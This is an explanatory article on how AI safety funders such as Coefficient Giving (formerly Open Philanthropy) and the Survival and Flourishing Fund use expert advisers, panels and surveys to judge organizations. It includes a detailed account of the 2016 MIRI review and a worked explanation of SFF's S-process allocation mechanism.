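# Expert ratings and surveys as evidence about AI safety organizations

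## What peer ratings are and why funders of AI safety use them

An AI safety organization is a group, usually a nonprofit or a university laboratory, that tries to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some do technical research, such as finding ways to detect deception in a language model. Others draft policy, test new models for dangerous abilities, or train newcomers to the field. They have little to sell, so most depend on grants and donations, and funders must decide which groups deserve the money. Many funders rely on peer ratings, which are judgements of an organization's value by people who work in the same field or a nearby one. Raters may also judge a whole agenda, which is a line of research based on a shared idea of how to make AI safer. Several organizations often pursue the same agenda.

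### Why nobody can observe the effect

Donors to global health can often rely on counted outcomes. If a charity hands out bed nets against malaria, researchers can compare the number of deaths in villages that received nets with the number in villages that did not. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, built its reputation on evidence of this kind. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, an essay about what the crowdfunding platform Manifund could do for donors, describes an attempt to evaluate AI safety groups in the same spirit. After about twenty hours of thought, the author had narrowed the field to six organizations that were seeking donations, but was still "pretty unsure how to rank" them. The essay lists long feedback loops and high downside risks among the obvious obstacles.

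Donors would learn little about an AI safety organization's effect by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, because it happens once or not at all and there is no second world without the organization to compare with ours. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and that one organization may have cut it to 9.9%, which would be a superb result. A donor thinks it equally likely that the organization did this or achieved nothing. The chance of decades passing without a catastrophe was 90.1% if the organization succeeded and 90% if it achieved nothing, so by Bayes' rule that outcome should raise the donor's confidence that it succeeded from 50% to about 50.03%. A catastrophe would lower it to about 49.7%.

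Donors can check whether a group published its paper, whether engineers at an AI company read it, and perhaps whether the company changed how it trains its models, but they cannot see whether this prevented an accident. It can even be unclear whether the work reduced or increased risk, because a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable, and so speed up the development of the systems that people worry about.

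Funders can't learn much from their past records either. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, expects most of its early-stage AI grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. A funder who has made fifty such grants may have only one or two successes to learn from. The operators of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that opened in 2026, write that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad, and even fewer that applicants would find hard to game.

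That leaves the opinion of people who understand the work, which matters most for new groups. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the funder's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution. This new organization, led by Geoffrey Irving, will work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). It had no results of its own to inspect, so the funder had to judge the plan and the people.

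### Advisers, panels and surveys

Funders and researchers collect expert opinion in three main ways:

- Technical advisers are experts whom a funder consults repeatedly and whose views its staff weigh, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did in its 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- A panel consists of recommenders, each of whom values the applications and directs part of a funder's money, as in the S-process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).
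- A survey puts the same questions to many researchers, and its organizer summarizes their answers, usually as an average.

All three can produce a number or a ranking, and readers can easily forget that the raters may have been answering different questions.

### Four questions behind one score

Kestrel Lab is an invented organization. Its eight researchers write software to prove mathematically that a small neural network will never produce certain outputs. Four experts each give the lab a score out of ten.

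Experts can give the same lab very different scores because they answer different questions. One asks whether the work is technically good, and gives the lab a 9 because the proofs are correct and difficult. Another asks whether the work is relevant to the risk, and gives a 3 because they expect danger from models millions of times larger and see no sign that the method will scale to them. A third talks to the intended users, engineers at AI companies, and gives an 8 because they run the software every week and like it, though mostly for catching ordinary bugs in small filtering models. The last asks whether another dollar would do good, and gives a 1 because a foundation has just covered the lab's budget for three years and the lab cannot find anyone else worth hiring.

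The average is a little over 5, which is not the right answer to any of the questions. The experts also appear to disagree sharply, though each might have accepted the other three scores if asked about them separately. A donor choosing where to give today most needs the answer to the last question, which depends on facts outside the lab and can change overnight when another funder makes a grant. A student choosing where to work might care much more about relevance.

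Some procedures fix in advance the question that raters answer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that recommenders enter a marginal utility function for each application, which estimates how much good each further dollar would do as the grant grows. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* suggests a lighter method, a row of buttons with which experts could react to a project on Manifund. Some of these would record judgments that an average score would hide. One reads "Right idea, wrong team", which separates relevance from execution, and another would mark a project as an unlikely bet worth backing for its large upside.

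### The funders and their size

Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the largest funder in the field. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at $400 million, but it also counts grants from a second fund for global catastrophic risks.

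Because of that rapid growth, a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. When so few people decide so quickly, their decisions depend heavily on their own judgement and that of the people they happen to consult.

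SFF is roughly a tenth of that size. It organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, the programmer who helped found Skype. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and ended with $34.33 million in recommended grants. SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, including new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It publishes what each group of recommenders backed, so outsiders can partly see how their judgements differ. According to SFF, the three recommenders on its 2025 freedom track, which looks for projects that guard against concentrated power, directed $1,561,000 to MIRI. The six on the main track directed $46,000 to it, and the three on the fairness track directed nothing. These sums also depend on each track's budget and perhaps on what other recommenders were already funding, so they can't be read as scores. Still, a donor who saw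 only the total of $1,607,000 would not know that almost all of it came from the three freedom-track recommenders.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is much smaller and is closing. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in that single August. Its managers were mostly researchers and heads of organizations who spent a minority of their time on grantmaking, on the theory that people who do the work judge it best. The managers did not hand the name to successors because, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". EA Funds has therefore started a separate Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team, about $1 million in initial funding, and grants that will typically be under $150,000.

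Longview Philanthropy mainly advises large donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that it directed $60 million in 2025 and roughly estimates $350 million for 2026 by doubling a half-year figure. Longview's public pooled fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, was always a small part of this. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page reports a little over $3.5 million in grants since August 2022. The staff write there that they are closing the fund because a public fund takes sustained attention and their strength is advising major donors.

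Lightcone Commons is a newcomer that runs on the S-process. It lets several funders choose which evaluators to follow and share the cost of grants they all want to make. Its organizers expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

### How ratings reach small donors

People with a few hundred dollars to give seldom meet a technical adviser. For years they usually gave through a pooled fund, whose managers decide where the donations go. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy took in $1.5 million for its pooled fund from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. Such donors rely on the managers' judgement and often see less of the reasoning behind it than rich donors do. Longview, for example, offers people who give over $100,000 access to private funds, and sends the reports on those funds only to their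 donors.

Some donors rely on Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, to assess grantmakers and pass money to those it trusts. Its Risks and Resilience Fund relied on the LTFF and Longview's pooled fund, so the two closures have left it short of grantmakers to rely on. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the staff approached eight possible replacements and found one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can declines to apply its earlier assessment of the LTFF to that fund's successor, because the team is new. Until its next evaluations, in early 2027, it has no AI fund that it has both evaluated and still recommends.

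Published recommendations are the other main channel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists sums that the fund's recommenders would have liked organizations to receive beyond what Tallinn provided. The fund also arranges pledges from Tallinn to match outside gifts to chosen groups. Individual recommenders also publish advice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sat on the freedom track in 2025, used to write a long annual guide to nonprofits. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) is a shorter update with his top picks.

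Even donors who distrust the experts make some use of them. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) says its author is unqualified to evaluate AI policy groups but trusts nobody else enough to delegate the task. When Palisade Research, one of the author's favoured groups, did not answer emails about its finances, the author treated Palisade's place on SFF's list as a sign that it could use more money.

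The lack of a grant from a major funder can also serve as a rating. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* reports that would-be donors worry that a project may not be worth supporting if the big funders have passed it over. They may be reading too much into this, since a group might never have applied, or might have missed out for reasons that outsiders can't learn. The essay quotes the director of one organization that Open Philanthropy turned down as not knowing "what criteria or measurement system they're using".

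### Reliability and validity

Peer ratings can be judged by their reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated, and it is reflected in how closely raters agree. Validity is how well a score tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is an organization's effect on risk.

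A measurement can be reliable and still wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads six kilograms too high gives each member of a family the same wrong reading every time. A donor could accept a fault like that in peer ratings, since it wouldn't change how the organizations ranked. A scale that responded to height would be worse, because it could show a thin, tall son as heavier than his stout father. The family might take years to notice, since tall people tend to weigh more and the readings would look sensible and repeat perfectly. Peer ratings would have this second fault if experts agreed closely about which organizations were famous and scored them accordingly.

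Anyone can test reliability by asking a second group of experts and checking whether they agree with the first. Testing validity directly would require a known measure of effects on catastrophic risk, which nobody has, so researchers rely on indirect checks, such as whether highly rated work later proves useful. Very low agreement among raters would also count against validity, because random ratings can't track real effects.

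### Five views and what divides them

Some funders think it best to pick a few technical advisers, test their judgement over years, and weigh their reasons as well as their verdicts. Defenders of panels think the best projects often divide experts, so they would let a single recommender fund a project the others doubt. Advocates of surveys prefer to ask the whole field, because the errors of many raters partly cancel out and funders don't have to know in advance whom to trust. Critics of the AI safety community's habits want ratings from qualified outsiders, such as machine learning professors, who don't share its assumptions or friendships. Sceptics believe that ratings mostly reflect reputation, however funders gather them.

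Much of this dispute is about facts. If experts rarely agree about the same proposal, a rating from two or three of them depends largely on who was asked. The right response to disagreement depends on its source. Averaging reduces noise, the variation that reflects neither the work nor any stable view of the rater. But when raters differ in worldview, meaning their settled beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive and what makes it dangerous, averaging blends answers that cannot all be right. It also matters whether raters form their own judgements, since a hundred people repeating three opinions provide about as much evidence as three people. In a small field, many raters know, employ or compete with the people they rate, and the size of the resulting bias is disputed. The last question is whether highly rated organizations go on to achieve more than the rest.

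## The case for trusting chosen technical advisers

Very few people can judge difficult AI safety research, because a good judge must understand the technical work and have thought hard about how advanced AI might go wrong. If a funder polls fifty researchers and only five meet both conditions, the average rating mostly reflects the guesses of the other forty-five. Supporters of technical advisers would rather find those five, pay them to read for days, and question them about their reasons.

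### Choosing people instead of adding up scores

Holden Karnofsky explained this approach in *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), when he and Cari Tuna were signing off on Open Philanthropy's grants. Some funders, he wrote, rely on a process in which several reviewers rate each proposal on fixed criteria and a formula combines their ratings, as often happens at the US National Institutes of Health. Karnofsky thought this suited governments, which need to look fair and avoid embarrassing failures. But applicants learn to write for the criteria, and the more judgements a funder combines, the less room it leaves for an unusual proposal that one well-informed person loves. He preferred to find people with deep knowledge of a field and defer to them. Helen Toner, drawing on her experience managing Open Philanthropy's grant process, added in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a funder can act on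 a more sophisticated argument if only a few people have to understand it.

Both were writing mainly about program officers, the staff who run a funder's grants in one field, but the argument extends easily to the outside experts whom those staff consult. It also explains why staff would want an adviser's reasons as well as a score. Suppose two advisers each give the invented Kestrel Lab 3 out of 10, one after finding an error in the lab's main proof and the other because they believe such proofs will never work for large models. Staff should respond differently to the two scores, because the lab can repair or admit the error, but it can only dispute the belief, not disprove it.

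Karnofsky conceded that everything then depends on picking the right people, and that he knew of no quick and reliable way to do it. People whom a funder trusts may also favour their friends. As a check, Open Philanthropy tried what he called a 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and feel excited about at least half of a program officer's grants. They had to imagine they could be persuaded of another 40% if they knew more, and they would accept the last 10% on trust. The rule was meant to help them understand enough of the officer's decisions to judge whether the officer deserved trust on the rest.

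### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

The best-documented use of advisers in AI safety is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. MIRI had switched to full-time technical research three years earlier, with an agenda it called Agent Foundations. Its researchers wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner would think, because they doubted anyone could make a very powerful AI system safe without understanding in principle how it reasons.

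Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Someone who hasn't computed a distant digit of π should consider 5 and 3 equally likely, even though the digit is fixed. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a probability of 1 for anything provable and 0 for anything disprovable. This research didn't fit well into any academic field, and Open Philanthropy found few people who clearly had the background to assess it.

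MIRI supplied five recent pieces of work that it considered noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, partly to show reviewers what an additional hire might produce. This also avoided older papers that Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, might have worked on. Four of the five pieces were papers, and two advisers read each paper in detail. The advisers were the AI researchers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

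Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Three of the papers had two outside reviewers each, and the fourth had only one because qualified reviewers were hard to find. This adds up to seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the discrepancy. The fifth result, called logical induction, was confidential and had not yet been written up, so MIRI presented it only to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk.

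Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outsiders whether the arguments were sound, new and difficult, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning, but not whether they made AI safer. He asked the advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and then to what extent further work of this kind would help with AI risk.

Meanwhile, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked with MIRI's staff many times. After the reviews came in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a full day to discuss them.

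### The verdicts and the grant

Most reviewers thought MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was studying would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks) led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) within 20 years.

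A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar did much better. It dealt with how a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks mathematical proofs, could reason about a system like itself. The outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work, but both advisers who read the paper doubted the problem would matter for practical AI systems. A funder who asked only about technical quality would have learned that this was MIRI's best submission but missed the reason to doubt its value.

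Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal. An average of the reviews would hardly have justified even that, but Open Philanthropy's staff had other reasons for the grant. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and was the most hopeful about MIRI, perhaps because he understood the problem better. MIRI had also been among the first to explain in detail why it might be hard to give an AI system the right values. It might draw more researchers into a neglected field, and MIRI's staff had put a great deal of time into the review.

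Defenders of advisers can fairly say the method worked well here, because the staff used knowledge that no rating formula would have captured. But it also left the staff a lot of freedom. They said they could see a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose the figure that best signalled their attitude to MIRI. Twelve reviewers and 100 hours of study helped them choose a figure within that range but did not narrow it.

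### MIRI's forecasts and replies

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. MIRI answered that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably would not be impressed unless they talked with its researchers for much longer than they had time to. Nate Soares, who had sent MIRI's probabilities as its executive director, later published them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with their verdicts.

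| Paper | Forecast: good / "meh" / bad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% / 65% / 25% | Technically impressive, according to its one outside reviewer |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Interesting area, unexciting result |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Adds little to existing knowledge; gaps in a central proof |

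Soares's general expectation was right. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it called the reviews "generally negative" and mostly in line with the forecasts. But he had thought Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was unlikely to get a good review, and it got the best one. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and said they did not establish the result, but suspected that MIRI could fix them with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

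Soares also accepted many of the other criticisms, and agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very interesting alone. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for respecting logical relations, so that the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a method for learning from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. He said the surprise was that the simple methods for reaching these two goals conflicted. Work on that conflict led to logical induction, the result that no outside reviewer had seen.

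Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had raised a more general objection in advance. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores. Reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think these ideas obvious, so it would be a mistake for them to look for difficult mathematics. That could well be true, but trivial work also looks obvious to reviewers, so a funder can't use the argument to tell the two apart.

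The exchange was most useful where it uncovered the beliefs behind the ratings. Soares thought that two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Nobody can settle either question by checking a proof, and Open Philanthropy could have collected many more scores for these papers without discovering these disagreements.

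Even so, the two sides misunderstood each other badly. Soares believed he had told Beckstead that these papers were weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was discounting only the outsiders' reviews, and they gave the advisers' reviews considerable weight. Soares was surprised by this, and the staff hadn't expected him to be. He blamed himself for explaining MIRI's thinking poorly, since a summary that Dewey wrote partway through had already revealed many misunderstandings. He would also have picked different papers if the aim had been to impress outsiders. He gave one paper that Open Philanthropy left out, on what game theorists call the grain of truth problem, at least a 40% chance of a good outside review.

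### What could have changed either side's mind

If reviewers would have been equally unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made progress, their reviews contained no information about its progress. A weaker version of MIRI's warning is easier to believe. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of praising a paper that is real progress and a 10% chance of praising one that isn't. A donor who starts out 50% confident that the paper is real progress should drop only to about 44% if the reviewer doesn't praise it, but should rise to 75% if the reviewer does. On these assumptions, MIRI could reasonably discount one poor review, but not a long run of them unless the reviewers all shared a blind spot.

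Soares did say he would have been very surprised if an adviser had claimed to understand both the paper and precisely why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and had still found that the paper had no bearing on the question. One adviser came fairly close to this when reviewing Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which was about a different problem. The adviser had considered that problem "in significant detail" and thought it would probably not arise for systems that judge their own reliability as people do. Soares agreed with most of that, and replied that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make AI safe. That may be so, but a funder might wonder what an adviser could have found in the papers that would have counted against the agenda.

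Open Philanthropy's position was not much easier to test. Its advisers had made a conditional prediction about the years up to 2036, far too late to guide a grant in 2016. Open Philanthropy also wrote that renewing the grant after two years would probably require a clearer case for MIRI's relevance, impressive results from its newer work on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". A sympathetic funder could almost always find something that met the last condition.

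### One enthusiastic expert and $3.75 million

In 2017, Dewey put the chance that the agenda would significantly help researchers build safe AI, if it ever matured, at about 10%. He would have said about 20% if researchers had done relatively little other work on the problem. The advisers influenced this estimate. Their lack of enthusiasm was probably his most important evidence of what capable AI researchers thought of the work, and the alternative he favoured, training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, drew heavily on Christiano's writing. But Dewey respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be a mistake to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. He wanted someone to fund the agenda, since few others would, but was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand it.

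Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It renewed and increased its support sooner than it had expected, mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction. The unnamed reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated this person as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

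Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, given the opinions and arguments of most of its advisers. But it had become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had by then made several other grants in AI safety. This reasoning makes sense for a funder that hopes for a few great successes, because one well-informed enthusiast can show that a long shot is worth backing even when most experts doubt it.

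One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence if the funder kept asking until it found an enthusiast, because almost any work will eventually find an admirer. If each of ten experts has a 10% chance of praising worthless work, and they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will praise it. Open Philanthropy had looked for an enthusiastic reviewer before without success, so the praise it eventually found deserves some discount. The discount should be modest, because the new reviewer was reading a stronger result than the ones that had disappointed the outsiders in 2016. A donor could not work out the right discount without knowing how many people Open Philanthropy had asked.

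### From advisers to a committee

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had changed how it set the size of grants to MIRI and several other large grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from each organization, discussed it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy set the grants by averaging their proposals. It hoped this process would make its judgements less idiosyncratic, and it chose an average over a majority vote so that one member's enthusiasm could still raise a grant.

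Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists the first committee-set grant to MIRI as $2,652,500 over two years. When MIRI (2019) announced the award, before a later addition, it expected Open Philanthropy's support to rise from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. In 2020 the committee's combined judgements produced a grant of $7,703,750, more than fifteen times Open Philanthropy's first grant of $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's only explanation was that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier years. Donors could read pages of argument about the 2016 grant, but little more than the committee's total for the 2020 one.

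Open Philanthropy acknowledged the committee's limits. It did not think it was giving these organizations the oversight it ideally would, and it warned that individual donors sometimes imagined its investigations were deeper than they were. A large grant therefore may not mean that experts have read the work closely. Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two staff teams.

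### Advisers at Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and advisers still influence what it funds. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for about $40 million in technical AI safety grants across 21 research areas, which staff chose in consultation with technical advisers. Stars marked the favourite areas, while entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence faced a high bar. The staff admitted that the list was biased towards areas they knew. They were willing to fund some work outside it, but researchers whose subject is missing from such a list may never apply, leaving no review of their work that others could criticize.

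Individual grants now depend mostly on the funder's own experts. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical grant, in which an investigator questions the applicant, writes up the case and seeks approval from senior staff. The outline includes no regular stage for outside reviewers. The investigation usually takes one to three months, and investigators must disclose certain close relationships that could create a conflict of interest. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, they also forecast how likely their grants are to succeed and track the results, so the funder has some record of whose judgement has been good.

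Staff still consult outsiders. The training programme MATS offers a place with the technical team, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving* says the fellow's tasks include interviewing external experts and gathering many people's opinions for future calls for proposals. These tasks mostly help staff decide what sort of work to look for, which is very different from having two advisers read every paper.

Grant budgets have grown much faster than the time available for such reading. Jake Mendel reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the technical team had three grant investigators and would make more than $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million the year before. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI, or one hour for every $5,000 granted. At that rate, $140 million would take 28,000 hours, or about fourteen years of full-time work for one person. MIRI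 was unusually hard to assess, and few grants need so much study. Still, Mendel acknowledged that the team sometimes neglects an area because it lacks "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad".

Hiring an expert can fix that. Mendel used to work on mathematical theory, and a colleague commented under his essay that without him the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Another commenter, after three calls with Coefficient Giving, thought most of its grantmakers still lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, and believed that hiring one person who had it could roughly double the money that was really well directed.

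The critic wants the funder to trust different experts. This is awkward for the adviser model, because a funder that can't judge the research also struggles to judge who understands it. Open Philanthropy faced a version of this problem in 2016, when the adviser with the longest experience of the subject was also the most favourable to MIRI. It could treat his optimism as deeper insight or as one opinion among four, and it couldn't determine from the reviews alone which was right.

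*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), an appeal for job applicants by Coefficient Giving's staff, says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes served as a recommender for SFF, asked in reply why grantmakers needed to be so rare. SFF temporarily takes on people who direct millions of dollars using common sense after a month or two of investigation. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

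A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the new staff would spend most of their time planning and finding founders for projects nobody had proposed, which takes far more knowledge than responding to applications. The grantmaker also knew of specific information that counted against some of SFF's choices, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choices. The grantmaker did not say how often extra time had changed a decision at Coefficient Giving.

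## The case for panels that fund what one member champions

A funder that can't tell which expert to trust could choose several and let each direct part of the money. The funder would not have to decide who is right about a project, and an applicant would need to convince only one of the experts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has advised Jaan Tallinn, and at times other funders, in roughly this way since 2019, through its S-process (short for "simulation process"). *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that the results do not show the group's average opinion, because one excited recommender counts for more than general approval.

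### Why back what most experts doubt

Suppose six experts estimate how much good a grant to each of two projects would do. All six rate the first project at 20. Five rate the second at 0, and the sixth rates it at 100. The averages are 20 and about 17, so a committee that averaged the estimates would fund the first. But if lone enthusiasts are right more than one time in five, funding the second would do more good in expectation.

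Defenders of this approach think that risky projects worth funding on one expert's judgment are common in AI safety, where a few projects may matter far more than the rest and a new idea may make sense only to someone who has worked on the problem for years. A project with one admirer may also have no other source of funding, while projects that most experts like can seek money from other funders.

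Oliver Habryka, who built much of the S-process software, made a related complaint about conventional funders in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund. He said that Longview Philanthropy has to choose grants that look credible and are easy to explain, and that this often loses 99% of the possible good. Anyone who must justify each grant to a donor or a committee faces this pressure, though the 99% figure is rhetorical.

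### How the S-process works

Tallinn begins by asking people whose judgement he respects whether they would like to be recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who first served in the second half of 2021, wrote afterwards that Tallinn chose among the volunteers partly at random, while also looking for varied perspectives and a mix of newcomers and veterans. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), written after his fourth round, Mowshowitz says the core process has stayed the same since his first, apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications.

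The recommenders look through the applications, declare any conflicts of interest, and draw a curve for each applicant showing the value of each further dollar. In 2021 they set three things: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those points. By default it is a straight line:

$$v(x) = v_0\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

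Here $v_0$ is the value of the first dollar, $L$ is the last useful dollar, and $x$ is what the applicant has received so far. If a recommender values the first dollar at 10 and thinks the applicant could use $200,000, then once the applicant has $100,000, the next dollar is worth 5. In 2021 recommenders could also draw a curve for "hold", an imaginary applicant representing money saved for a later round.

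Then they meet to argue. The software flags disagreements, and the recommenders vote on which applications to discuss. They can redraw their curves until the end of the last meeting.

Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. These curves set the recommenders' budgets, and software simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and at each turn the software assigns $1,000 of one person's budget to the applicant that person most values funding further, given its current funding. If someone else has already funded a recommender's favourite, the money goes to the next choice. Funders can rerun the simulation with different weights and adjust the final amounts by hand (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

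Habryka thinks it matters a great deal that the funder decides last. A donor can read the recommenders' reasoning and see exactly which grants another million dollars would fund before deciding whether to give it.

### Two recommenders and three applicants

Suppose two recommenders, A and B, have $50,000 each. A is enthusiastic about organization X and thinks Y is worthless, B thinks the reverse, and both think Z is fairly good. Every curve falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000.

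| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value for the first dollar | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B's value for the first dollar | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Grants from two separate budgets of $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Grants from one averaged recommender with $100,000 | about $24,000 | about $24,000 | about $53,000 |

A spends everything on X because, even after $50,000, A values the next dollar there at 7.5, compared with 6 at Z. B spends everything on Y for the same reason. Z gets nothing, although it is the only applicant that both of them like.

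A recommender with the average of their curves would value the first dollar at 5 for X, 5 for Y and 6 for Z. About $33,000 would go to Z before the value of another dollar there fell to 5, and the three would share the rest.

Both A and B should prefer the averaged result, because it does about 14% more good by each one's own curves. Under separate budgets, if each moved a dollar to Z, A would lose 7.5 units of good at X and gain about 12 at Z, but neither has a reason to move a dollar alone. Mowshowitz suggested in 2021 that the software first pay for organizations that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money, and then divide what was left.

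Averaging works less well if recommenders understate their enthusiasm. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates for different organizations should differ by factors of ten or more, but nobody in his round entered numbers that far apart. Suppose A and B each believe their favourite's first dollar is worth 60, ten times as much as Z's, but write down 10. By A's real beliefs, separate budgets now do about 64% more good than averaging. If both had written 60, averaging would have given X and Y $50,000 each, as separate budgets do. Separate budgets depend mostly on each recommender ranking the organizations correctly, while an average also depends on how strongly each is willing to state a preference.

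Separate budgets do give recommenders a reason to leave shared favourites to each other. If A and B had $100,000 each and were honest, X and Y would get about $91,000 apiece and Z about $18,000. If A pretended Z was worthless, X would get $100,000 and B would still put $12,500 into Z. A would slightly prefer that result. Habryka told Chen that the funder should watch for such gaming and can punish it by moving last. Mowshowitz thinks any attempt would be obvious, and he praises SFF for getting recommenders to play fair.

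### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

SFF now uses both methods. Its Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated panel member whose curves are the equally weighted average of the real recommenders' curves. It directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025, about a tenth each year.

In the 2025 results from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the simulated member supported 31 of the 88 listed projects. About 42% of its money went to three organizations: the research group FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. FAR AI received $676,000 from the simulated member and $243,000 from all the human recommenders together. It seems to have been much like Z in the example, an applicant that many recommenders valued but few put first.

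The simulated member representing the average opinion allocated nothing to MIRI, while the human recommenders gave it more than $1.6 million. The typical recommender may still have seen some value in MIRI. The simulated member takes turns with the others, so an enthusiast may have already funded everything at MIRI that the average opinion would have supported.

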